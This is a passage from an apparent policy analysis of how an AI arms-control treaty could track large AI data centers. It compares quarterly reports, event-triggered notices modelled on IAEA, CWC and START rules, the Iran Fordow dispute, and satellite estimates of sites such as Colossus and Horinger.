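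More filings also mean more honest mistakes. Suppose a country has 100 sites and makes an error in 1% of its entries. An annual list would contain one error on average, while a year of quarterly lists would contain four. Other governments might suspect that any of these errors was deliberate. A short filing deadline could raise the error rate, because companies would have less time to check their figures while crews were still installing chips. But a mistake in a quarterly list can be corrected in three months instead of twelve.

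States could avoid much of this extra work if most entries stay the same. Each quarter, they could file a short update that lists only new sites and changes in capacity and confirms that everything else is unchanged, with fuller details sent once a year. Similarly, the BIS proposal would not have required companies to repeat what they had already told the bureau.

Deadlines also need some form of enforcement, because a 30-day filing deadline is of little use if states routinely take 90 days. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require data centers to disclose their ownership and energy use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. Based on Cleanview's estimate of earnings, a 210-megawatt cluster brings in about $6 million to $7 million a day. The fine would easily exceed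 the cost of filing, but it might not deter a company that expected to gain more by keeping a cluster secret. An international body would also find it harder to fine a government.

The risk to confidentiality is probably the hardest burden to reduce. An annual declaration mostly reveals what a company has already built, but a quarterly report with a six-month look-ahead also reveals what it is about to build, which competitors and investors would like to know. BIS proposed to treat the information as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted an explicit exemption from public-records requests.

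The groups had good reason to object to filing by email. SIIA noted that sending an encrypted file and its password in separate emails offers little protection if an intruder gets into the inbox. The problem would be worse under a treaty, because the reports would go to rival governments or to an inspectorate with staff from many countries. A current list of large clusters, including unannounced ones, would interest spies and could help someone planning an attack. Leaving out a cluster's future users and the models they plan to train there would protect some commercial secrets, but the reports would still have to give each site's location because inspectors can't prepare for a visit without it.

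### Quarterly reports for the largest sites only

A treaty could require quarterly reports only from the largest data centers and keep annual declarations for the rest. In a mid-2026 dataset from Epoch AI, 14 sites had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of March 2026. They held about three quarters of the dataset's computing power, though their share of the world total is smaller because the dataset concentrates on large sites. Reporting on those 14 sites every quarter would produce 56 site entries a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require much more work, because its 90-day updates extend to far smaller clusters.

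The threshold would have to apply to planned capacity as well as to chips already running. If only sites already running more than 100,000 chips had to report quarterly, Colossus 1 would not have started doing so until after the rapid construction that the reports were meant to catch.

A high threshold for quarterly reports could also miss smaller violations. CoreWeave's building at Dalton, for example, would still report annually. A company could also split a large project into several clusters just below the threshold, though counting all the chips under one owner or on one fast network would make this harder. If a treaty set limits as low as 10^24 FLOP, most of the clusters capable of breaking them would still report only once a year. Quarterly reports from the largest sites would work better with a limit nearer 10^26 FLOP, because a cluster the size of Dalton's, with about 32,000 H100-equivalents,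 would need about three months at 40% use to reach it.

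## Notices triggered by events, from the decision to build to start-up

Quarterly reports still leave three months between reference dates. An event-triggered notice avoids that wait because it is due within a set time of a named event, such as the delivery of the first chips. If the event comes early enough in a project, other governments learn about the data center before it starts running, however quickly the company builds it.

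The hard part is choosing which event should trigger the notice. A decision to build gives the most warning but is difficult to date. It is easier to determine when a cluster reaches 100,000 chips, but the cluster is already running by then.

### Events that could trigger a notice

The table lists seven possible triggers in their usual order. The warning times come from Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and Abilene.

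| Event | Who knows of it | How clearly a treaty could define it | Warning before start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision or financing | Executives, lenders, partners | Poorly, because companies commit in stages | Longest |
| Permit or land clearing | Local officials, contractors, neighbors | Well on open land, less well for a converted building | About 4 to 16 months from first visible work |
| Power contract or turbine order | Utility or equipment supplier | Well, but the purpose may be unclear | From years to none |
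| Chip order | Chipmaker, server maker, buyer | Well, but the order may not name a site | Depends on the wait for chips |
| Chip delivery | Supplier, carrier, site operator | Very well, because chips can be counted | 19 to 117 days |
| First power to the chips | Site operator | Well, if testing counts | Days or weeks |
| Crossing a capacity threshold | Site operator | Well, once the unit is fixed | None, unless planned capacity counts |

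A large project rarely results from a single decision. Construction at Abilene was well under way when heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the Stargate joint venture had not yet signed any contracts. Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. If the venture's first contract had been the trigger, no notice would have been due. The closing date of a loan is more definite, but a company that uses its own cash doesn't need a loan.

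Permits can give long warning where developers need them. Texas developers tell a state agency when they expect to finish each building. By July 2026, filings for one Stargate campus gave completion dates in April and May 2028 for its ninth and tenth buildings, according to Epoch AI (2026). The air-permit application for Abilene contained blueprints of the first two buildings. But permit rules differ from place to place, and xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had a permit.

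A power contract gives a date and a number of megawatts, and the utility can confirm both, but it doesn't show what the customer will do with the electricity. Chip orders are also limited as evidence, because a buyer can order chips for one site and install them at another. xAI took some of its first chips from Tesla's deliveries, so a notice based on Tesla's order would probably have named the wrong company and the wrong place.

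Chip delivery is easier to check because the supplier and the site operator can both report it. If only one report arrives, inspectors know the other is missing.

### What the notices would have shown at Colossus 1 and Abilene

The table assumes that each notice would have arrived five days after its event. For Colossus 1, it counts the days from the notice to 2 September 2024, when the site reached 100,000 chips. For Abilene, it counts the days to 26 September 2025, when the first building was fully running.

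| Event | Colossus 1 | Days of warning | Abilene | Days of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision or financing | Undated; first public traces in December 2023 | 241 to 271 | Undated; presumably before land clearing | More than 478 |
| First visible work | 24 April 2024 | 126 | 31 May 2024 | 478 |
| Public announcement | 5 June 2024 | 84 | 21 January 2025 (Stargate program) | 243 |
| Permit for gas turbines | July 2025 | None; ten months late | Undated | – |
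| Grid supply | Unfinished in January 2025 | None | Substation from 2022 | At least 995 |
| Chip order | Undated | – | Undated | – |
| First racks delivered | About 23 July 2024 | 36 | June 2025 | 83 to 112 |
| First chips running | 11 August 2024 | 17 | Undated | – |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents running | 2 September 2024 | None; 5 days late | 26 September 2025 | None; 5 days late |

The dates for visible work, the turbine permit and the Abilene racks come from Epoch AI. The delivery date at Colossus 1, 23 July, is an inference, counted back 19 days from the first hall's start-up on 11 August. Nvidia gave 19 days as the time between the first rack and the start of training. If the hall started in July, as some accounts say, the racks arrived earlier.

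The first visible work would have been the most useful trigger. Even at Colossus 1, a notice at that point would have given inspectors four months to prepare. A notice triggered by the first racks would have come 36 days before the full cluster was running, but only 14 days before the first hall started. Inspectors who needed 30 days to arrange a visit and install equipment would have been too late for that hall.

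The two power triggers would have worked badly, giving notice too early in Abilene and too late in Memphis. The Abilene substation existed two years before anyone cleared land for the AI buildings, so a notice in 2022 would have pointed to a site with no AI project to inspect. In Memphis, the main grid connection came only after start-up. The old factory already had some power of its own, so a treaty that used "first power" would have to specify power to the computing equipment.

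Visible work is a weaker trigger for conversions than the table suggests. Outsiders could see xAI add a road, but a company that moved into a building with good access could do much of its early work indoors. The treaty would therefore need to count the start of interior work, or the purchase or lease of a building for AI use, as the start of construction.

### The IAEA's early design information rule

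Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this choice. The IAEA needs a plant's design in advance to check the layout and plan its monitoring. Each country's main inspection agreement comes with detailed rules called Subsidiary Arrangements, and Code 3.1 of those rules sets the deadline for submitting the design. Under the old version, which in Iran's case dated from 1976, the design was normally due at least 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material.

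*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history of the IAEA's reforms, points out that the old deadline for giving notice depended on when the state chose to bring in nuclear material. A state could therefore finish an entire plant without telling the agency and still comply. Even when a state gave notice, inspectors could arrive too late to check details visible only early in construction.

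The IAEA changed the rule after the 1991 Gulf War, when its inspectors found an extensive secret nuclear-weapons program in Iraq. Iraq had kept undeclared production plants around the country and had done some of its secret work at a research center that inspectors were already visiting. The agency's staff told its governing board that experience had shown that 30 to 180 days' notice was not enough. They proposed that states provide a preliminary design as soon as they decided to build.

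The nuclear-weapon states mostly supported the change, but others raised practical objections. Germany, Canada, Cuba and Egypt thought it would be hard to tell so early what information was relevant. Bulgaria noted that foreign designers might have to consent to its release. India and Zaire argued that early design information would be trivial and expensive to collect. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested asking for the information in stages, and the board adopted a staged version in February 1992.

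IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017), the agency's model text, sets out the stages.

| Information due | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design | As soon as the state decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever is earlier |
| Further design details | As the design develops, through construction and commissioning |
| Full questionnaire based on construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
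| Full questionnaire based on the finished plant | At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |
| Proposed significant changes to a plant | As soon as the state decides to make them |

Giving notice in stages answers much of the objection about early designs, because the first notice can contain little detail. It also gives inspectors several chances to catch an omission. A state that disputes when it "decided" to build still has a deadline tied to construction.

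An AI treaty couldn't copy the notice periods for nuclear plants without slowing builders down. Nuclear plants take years to build, so half a year's notice before construction is a comparatively small burden on their owners. At Colossus 1, that notice period would have been longer than the construction. Notice 180 days before the first visible work would have been due on 27 October 2023, more than a month before the project first appeared in public records.

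### Iran's suspension and the Fordow dispute

The board asked states to amend their own Subsidiary Arrangements, so its decision did not change every country's rules at once. Iran agreed to amend its arrangements in February 2003. On 29 March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the old version. The agency replied the next day that neither side could suspend the arrangements alone.

According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), Iran's refusal was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but it was difficult to conclude that following the old 180-day version broke the main agreement. The main agreement only required Iran to provide the design "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived, and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day version as meeting that requirement for some 22 years. Iran had room to argue because the exact trigger was set in a secondary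 document.

The argument became more serious on 21 September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second uranium-enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Inspectors who visited in late October found the plant at an advanced stage of construction. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but none had been installed. Iran said its nuclear organization had received the site in the second half of 2007, had started building then and planned to open the plant in 2011.

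Under the old rule, Iran's notice was more than nine months early, because the design was not due until July 2010 if nuclear material was to arrive no sooner than January 2011. Iran made a similar defense in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*, stressing that Iran itself had told the agency about the plant. Under the revised rule, the notice was at least 20 months late, even by Iran's own dates.

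If Iran had decided to build before the end of March 2007, it would have broken the revised rule while still accepting it. The evidence was mixed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes satellite images of construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Several member states also alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006.

Iran said the tunnels had not been dug for enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials cited the arrangement of the centrifuges as evidence. Fordow was to have about 190 in each linked group, compared with 164 at Iran's main plant, because the groups had to fit the available space. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) noted that Iran's nuclear chief had given 2008 as the start of construction, which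 would have been long after Iran withdrew from the revised rule.

Satellite images could narrow down the start of construction but not the date of the decision. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) concluded from them that work on the enrichment plant had probably begun before the second half of 2007. It added that Iran could have decided to build at any time before work became visible, and called on Iran to supply documents. The same problem would arise with a converted factory such as the Electrolux building, where an image of new equipment beside the building could date the work but not show when xAI chose the site.

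The IAEA held that the revised rule still applied and that Iran's notice was late even if Iran had decided to build in the second half of 2007, so it did not need to settle the date. It also said the late notice reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undisclosed plants under construction. In November 2009 the agency asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any. Its board repeated the request in a resolution that the United Nations (2009) circulated.

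Iran returned to the revised rule under the 2015 nuclear deal but again stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has since publicly announced new reactors without giving the agency their designs.

A notice can also be of little use. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the inspection never took place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The first notice under an AI treaty should include the site's coordinates, so that inspectors have them even if an inspection cannot take place.

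### Settling disputes faster than a company can build

The argument over Code 3.1 had lasted two and a half years when Iran disclosed Fordow. xAI built Colossus 1 in a little over four months. If an AI treaty allowed a state to withhold a notice while it disputed which event triggered the duty to give one, a cluster could easily be running before anyone settled the dispute.

The rules could instead require a state to file first and argue afterwards, and let it attach a note saying that the filing doesn't concede the legal point. Iran did something close to this in September 2009. When it sent the IAEA early information on Fordow and on a planned power plant at Darkhovin, it cited a wish to cooperate rather than a legal duty. The IAEA got the information, though late, while the two sides still disagreed about the law.

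Using several triggers would also limit the damage from a dispute over when a company decided to build. A notice could be due when the company decides to build, starts physical work or receives its first chips, whichever comes first. If xAI had denied making any decision before April 2024, the new road would still have triggered a notice 126 days before the full cluster was running. Public announcements could also count as evidence of a decision. The IAEA's legal adviser relied on Iranian officials' statements to show that Iran had decided to build at Darkhovin.

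Notices triggered by events don't help if a state refuses to file them. But a refusal would be easier to recognize as a violation if the triggers were in the treaty itself rather than in a secondary document that each country negotiates separately.

### Forecasts and minimum notice for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a yearly forecast with notices of activities planned later. States must declare their expected Schedule 2 activities at least 60 days before each calendar year begins, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty. They must declare any additional activity planned after the annual declaration at least five days before it starts.

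Forecasts of this kind suit slow projects. The forecast for 2025 would have been due on 2 November 2024, when crews had already been on the Abilene site for five months and 328 days before its first building was fully running. The forecast for 2024 would have been due on 2 November 2023, which was probably too early to include Colossus 1, so xAI would have had to file a late addition. If the "activity" was running chips, that notice would have been due on 6 August 2024, five days before the first hall started up.

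Five days' notice is enough when a chemical plant that inspectors already know plans an extra production run, but a new data center needs far more because inspectors might have to travel, agree on access and install sensors.

The convention has a stricter rule for some facilities that are allowed to make the most dangerous chemicals, for example for medical research. States must declare a new one at least 180 days before it begins operating, according to the OPCW (2020). That deadline would have fallen on 6 March 2024 for the full cluster at Colossus 1, seven weeks before the first visible work. If xAI had filed only when that work began, the finished cluster would have had to sit idle for 49 days. At Cleanview's estimate of earnings per megawatt, the delay would have cost about $190 million to $220 million.

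A shorter minimum notice period would avoid most of that delay. With a 60-day rule, xAI could have filed on the first day of work and started every hall on schedule. Inspectors would have had two months to prepare, and nobody would have needed to establish when the company decided to build. Running any chips without having filed a notice at least 60 days earlier would be a violation.

On its own, this rule would have the same flaw as the old Code 3.1, because a state could lawfully wait until 60 days before start-up to disclose a site. It would work better alongside a notice at the start of construction.

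### Notices of change under the START treaties

The United States and Russia used notices to keep a shared count of their long-range nuclear weapons. Under START I, a 1991 treaty, each side had five days to report a change in the data on its weapons limited by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text. Each side also sent a complete update every six months.

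New START, which replaced it in 2011 and expired in February 2026, kept both parts. The two countries exchanged notices within days of a change and updated their shared database every six months, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) describes. Inspectors then checked the data on site.

Standard forms made the notices easy to compare. The US Department of Defense's copy of the form for transferring weapons to or from another country records the type and number of items, their unique identifiers, the date and the place. A version for AI data centers could record the model and number of chips, their serial numbers, the delivery date and the site's coordinates. Most of this would already be on the supplier's shipping papers.

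These notices mainly tracked changes in forces the other side already knew about. They are a good model for a campus that keeps growing, such as Abilene. They are less suited to a new site, because a notice five days after start-up gives inspectors no time to prepare.

### The EU AI Act's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU AI Act already uses an event trigger, though for models rather than buildings. The developer of a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

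At 40% use, 100,000 H100s pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days. A developer that waited until it crossed the threshold and then took the full two weeks would file 17 days after training began, when the run could have reached nearly six times the threshold. Under the second half of that rule, a developer that knew the planned size of the run would have to file earlier. According to the law's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they have to allocate computing power in advance.

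The Act also sensibly requires developers to notify the Commission even if they think their model poses no systemic risk, and lets them send their arguments with the notice. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate it as posing systemic risk.

But it is almost as hard to establish when a company knew something as when it decided something. A company could describe a run as an experiment that it might extend, and claim to have learned only near the end that it would cross the threshold. The notice also doesn't give early warning of a new data center, since a company can build the whole site before it plans a particular model. An arms-control treaty could use a similar rule for training runs but would need a separate one for the buildings.

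### Changed plans, split projects and expansions

Early notices will often describe projects that later change. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. A notice triggered by OpenAI's decision to expand would have named the wrong user, and if OpenAI had then withdrawn it, other governments might have thought that nobody was building there.

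The remedy is to attach the notice to the site, which could have a permanent number. The state would report any change of owner, user, size or expected start date under that number. A cancellation would count only once work had stopped. Frequent corrections would be a nuisance, but inspectors would learn more from a plan that changed three times than from having no plan.

Companies could split a project to stay below a threshold for notices, just as they could with quarterly reports. The sixteen buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle campus average about 43,000 H100-equivalents each. If a treaty required a notice for each building above 100,000, an average building there would not trigger one. Amazon did not design the campus to avoid a treaty, but a state that wanted to avoid one could copy the layout.

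Counting the whole campus would solve that case, but the treaty would still need a rule for adding up linked clusters in different cities. In Baker and colleagues' account, inspectors must rule out large, scattered collections of chips separately from hidden data centers.

A very low threshold makes splitting chips among sites impractical. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. To stay within that limit, the owner of 100,000 H100s would have to divide them among at least 6,250 sites. But the rules would also cover many small users who have no part in frontier AI.

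Expansion inside an existing building is harder to catch with triggers based on construction. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 276,000 H100-equivalents without a new computing hall. Crews added power and cooling equipment outside, but the growth would not have triggered a notice under a treaty that covered only land clearing or new buildings.

The IAEA's revised rule requires notice as soon as a state decides on a significant change to a plant. Under a more specific draft regulation from the UK government (2026), an operator must declare a preliminary design as soon as it decides on a design change that alters a nuclear facility's purpose, type or capacity. The operator must then declare a fuller design at least 200 days before the conversion starts.

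For data centers, each additional 25,000 H100-equivalents could trigger a notice before the chips arrive. Colossus 1 would have passed eleven such steps on its way to 276,000, though a single notice could cover several steps in one delivery. The count would have to be in H100-equivalents, not chips, because a company could raise its capacity considerably by swapping old chips for new ones. In July 2025, 30,000 newer chips added as much computing power as about 76,000 H100s.

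The treaty would also need to specify whether it counts installed chips or chips that the site can power. During the cooling work at Colossus 1 in autumn 2025, Epoch AI's estimate fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents and then recovered. Under a rule based on usable capacity, xAI would have crossed three steps down and three back up without moving any chips. Installed chips are the better measure for inspectors, because an owner can restore cooling more quickly than it can obtain new chips.

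### Telling "nothing happened" from "nobody reported"

If a country sends no notices for six months, other governments cannot tell whether it built nothing or built something and failed to report it. A scheduled return has a known due date, so a missing one is a sign that something is wrong.

New START's last years show what happens when both regular updates and notices stop. According to the US State Department (2025), Russia failed to provide the data due for 1 March 2023. The United States withheld its own update in response and stopped sending notices on 1 June. The missing update was obvious at once, but after June Russia could no longer assume that a month without an American notice meant nothing had changed on the American side.

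A periodic return that restates the full inventory lets inspectors find missed notices while the system is still working. They take the previous inventory, add or subtract every change reported in the notices, and compare the result with the new return. Suppose the return for the end of 2024 listed Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a notice in February 2025 reported another 100,000. If the return for the end of 2025 listed 276,000, inspectors would see that nobody had filed a notice for the remaining 76,000.

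To hide the omission, the state would have to falsify the return as well. It could excuse a missing notice as an oversight or a disagreement about the trigger, but a signed inventory that leaves out 30,000 chips is much harder to explain, particularly if inspectors can visit the building and count them.

The IAEA already keeps its accounts of nuclear material this way. Under the model text, states report each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month and send a complete list of the material at a plant within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. Twice a year the agency sends the state its own running total, and the state has 30 days to object. An AI inspectorate could do the same, which would reveal honest mistakes before they led to accusations.

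*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar inventory for data centers. Operators would confidentially submit a list of the chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment at each site. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve in the short term because no international body has the power to demand such lists. A treaty that created an inspectorate would remove that obstacle.

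The lists don't have to be long every time. Under START I, each side could replace several sections of its six-monthly update with a statement that nothing in them had changed. Such a statement takes one line, but a government that knowingly makes a false one can't later claim that it forgot to report a change.

If a company adds chips just after a reference date and nobody sends a notice, the change first appears in the next return, about T + L days later. That is 455 days with annual returns and a 90-day delay, or 121 days with quarterly returns and a 30-day delay. Serial numbers would strengthen the comparison, because two errors of the same size can cancel out in a total but not in a list of individual chips.

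The comparison can find only chips that appear in at least one document. If a state omits a site from both its notices and its inventory, the figures will still agree, and other governments will need evidence from outside the reporting system to find the site.

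## What satellites, permits and chip sales show between reports

A government can learn about a large data center without waiting for a report. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that such sites are hard to hide because their large outdoor cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. A rack of recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and the resulting heat has to leave the building. If outsiders can see every large site anyway, it might matter little whether states report once a year or four times.

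The history of Colossus 2 supports only part of this argument. Satellites photographed the land clearing there 233 days before the first cluster started up, so the work was visible. But Epoch AI launched its public record of data centers in November 2025, when that cluster was already running, and probably dated the early work from archived images. The images therefore don't show that anyone recognized the work in time.

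### How Epoch AI finds and dates a site

Most sites enter the record through a company announcement, a news story or another database. For example, Epoch AI's researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they then looked through images of one county, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

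Searching satellite images for data centers works for a county or a business park but is much harder for a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and better suited to following construction at a known address.

Once the researchers have an address, they use two kinds of satellite image. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, clouds permitting, and their ten-meter pixels are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which they get only occasionally. At Colossus 2, the world's most powerful site, Epoch AI's dated observations between September 2025 and June 2026 are 41 to 86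 days apart. The public therefore got a detailed view of the site only slightly more often than quarterly reports would have provided.

Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Permits add details that a photograph can't show. In the United States, backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity, and applications sometimes include blueprints. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less so at the largest sites. Many places do not publish permits, and the plans in them may change.

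By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and start-up for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. xAI built all of Colossus 1 in less time than that. Even counting from the first visible work there, 150 days would give a start-up date of 21 September 2024, 19 days after the 100,000 chips came online. The rule gives no useful date for a converted factory, because the roof is years old, so the researchers have to rely on the cooling and power equipment and on what the company discloses.

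### From cooling units to megawatts

The size estimate starts with the cooling equipment. Epoch AI compared hundreds of products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its dimensions and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the units also remove. To get the site's total power, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless they have better information.

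One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

The model is not always so accurate. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Overall, they estimate that 80% of the IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

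Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the researchers first treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, three to four times too much. They noticed the error because the figure was implausible for a building of that size, which they now list at 369 megawatts of IT power.

Using several independent sources can reduce the error. The researchers had six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

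### The dispute over Colossus 2

In January 2026 Epoch AI used this method to dispute Musk's claim about xAI's Colossus 2. Musk had announced that it was the first gigawatt-scale AI cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, a Ukrainian news report from 18 January. Epoch AI replied the next day that the site didn't have enough cooling to run the advertised 550,000 Nvidia chips at full power, even in winter. It put the cooling capacity at 350 megawatts and expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which 3DTested (2026) reposted.

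The uncertainty in the cooling model was too small to explain the difference. Even if the true capacity had been double the estimate, the equipment could have removed only 700 megawatts of heat, far short of a gigawatt.

SpaceX's own filing later supported the lower figure. The two clusters it listed in June had a total of 220,000 processors, less than half the number advertised in January, and the next expansion was still to come.

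Epoch AI has since revised its record to match the filing. SpaceX gave the first cluster's "compute power" as 210 megawatts, which the researchers take to mean the power of the servers alone. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives their figure of 239 megawatts of IT power for January. The same calculation gives 490 megawatts in April, with the second cluster, and 946 in June, with the expansion. Most of the information about size therefore came from the company, while the images supplied the dates and a rough check. In June, the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts, close to the calculated 946 but below it.

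If the whole site drew 1.4 times its IT power, it would have used about 690 megawatts in April and 1.3 gigawatts in mid-June. By these estimates, the May forecast was about right, while Musk's target of 1.5 gigawatts by April was about double the site's power draw that month.

A treaty would need to define its units to avoid arguments like this one. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of total power in the spring, but its IT power was still below that in Epoch AI's August update. Musk did not have to say which he meant, or whether he was counting planned capacity.

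### What the power figure leaves open

How much computing a site can do depends on its chips as well as its power, so even an exact power figure isn't enough to calculate it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how much difference the chips make.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei (Alibaba) | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
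| Horinger (Huawei) | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 139 | 100,000 | 720 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same IT power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing power. Across the table, computing power per megawatt ranges from 190 to 1,180 H100-equivalents, a sixfold difference that creates much more uncertainty than the error in the cooling model.

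When nobody has disclosed the chips in a data center, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. A new guess about the chips or their owner can change the estimated computing capacity by more than a third. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after replacing most of the assumed Ascend 910Cs with a mix of four chip models. The power figure barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. A week earlier, Epoch AI had named Meta as the probable chip owner at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and lowered the campus's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

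Satellite images can also miss chip upgrades inside a building. If xAI had used the original 139 megawatts at Colossus 1 to run the kind of chips it uses at Colossus 2, the site would have had about 163,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. Its power and cooling would have been the same, so a satellite image would show no difference.

Converted factories are hard to interpret for a different reason. The land cleared beside the Colossus 2 warehouse in February 2025 could have been for almost any industrial project. The chillers outside by 22 August were strong evidence of a data center, but start-up was then only 58 days away. An observer relying on images alone might have had two or three months of useful warning, rather than the full 233 days between the first visible work and start-up. Journalists and analysts knew about the project much earlier because xAI's purchases and Musk's posts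 were public.

### How much of the world the record covers

Epoch AI's record began with 13 sites, all in the United States. By the end of March 2026, the sites it covered had 5.2 million H100-equivalents running, about 26% of the world's AI computing power. That share can be reconstructed by estimating the world total for the same date. The total was more than 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and would have reached nearly 20 million by the end of March if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

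Coverage has improved quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% of the world's AI computing power in September, across 86 sites. By late November the record had 96 sites, and on 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The record could therefore be missing more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power, or less than a quarter.

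Most of what is missing is probably not secret. The record mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power without attracting much press. Coverage of clusters as large as Colossus 1 is presumably better than 46%, but nobody can calculate the figure without knowing how many sites are missing.

Public information about data centers is much less complete in China. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published estimates of the country's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data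 centers of all kinds and puts the total above 24 gigawatts. It sells this information, so it has some interest in describing the market as poorly measured.

Epoch AI's figures for four Chinese campuses (Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and Envision's at Ulanqab) add up to about 214,000 H100-equivalents. If China holds a tenth of the world's AI computing power, in line with its share since 2022, it had at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and the four campuses account for at most a seventh of them. The record includes other Chinese sites, so it covers more of China's computing power than that, but probably still a much smaller share than it covers worldwide.

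This matters more if Chinese developers build fast, and Everlyn and colleagues report that these developers routinely finish 100-megawatt data centers in less than twelve months. At Horinger's ratio, 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 48,000 H100-equivalents. Such a project could start and finish between two annual reference dates, and the public record might not include it either.

### What the Horinger study could establish

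Huawei's Horinger campus is a good test of outside observation because fewer company disclosures and permits were available than in the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They set aside the northern zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

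Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses small details in satellite images to work out when each building was running. In some images, the moving fans of the cooling towers left colored smears, and one image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower. The first building was running by 11 June 2025, 612 days after land clearing began.

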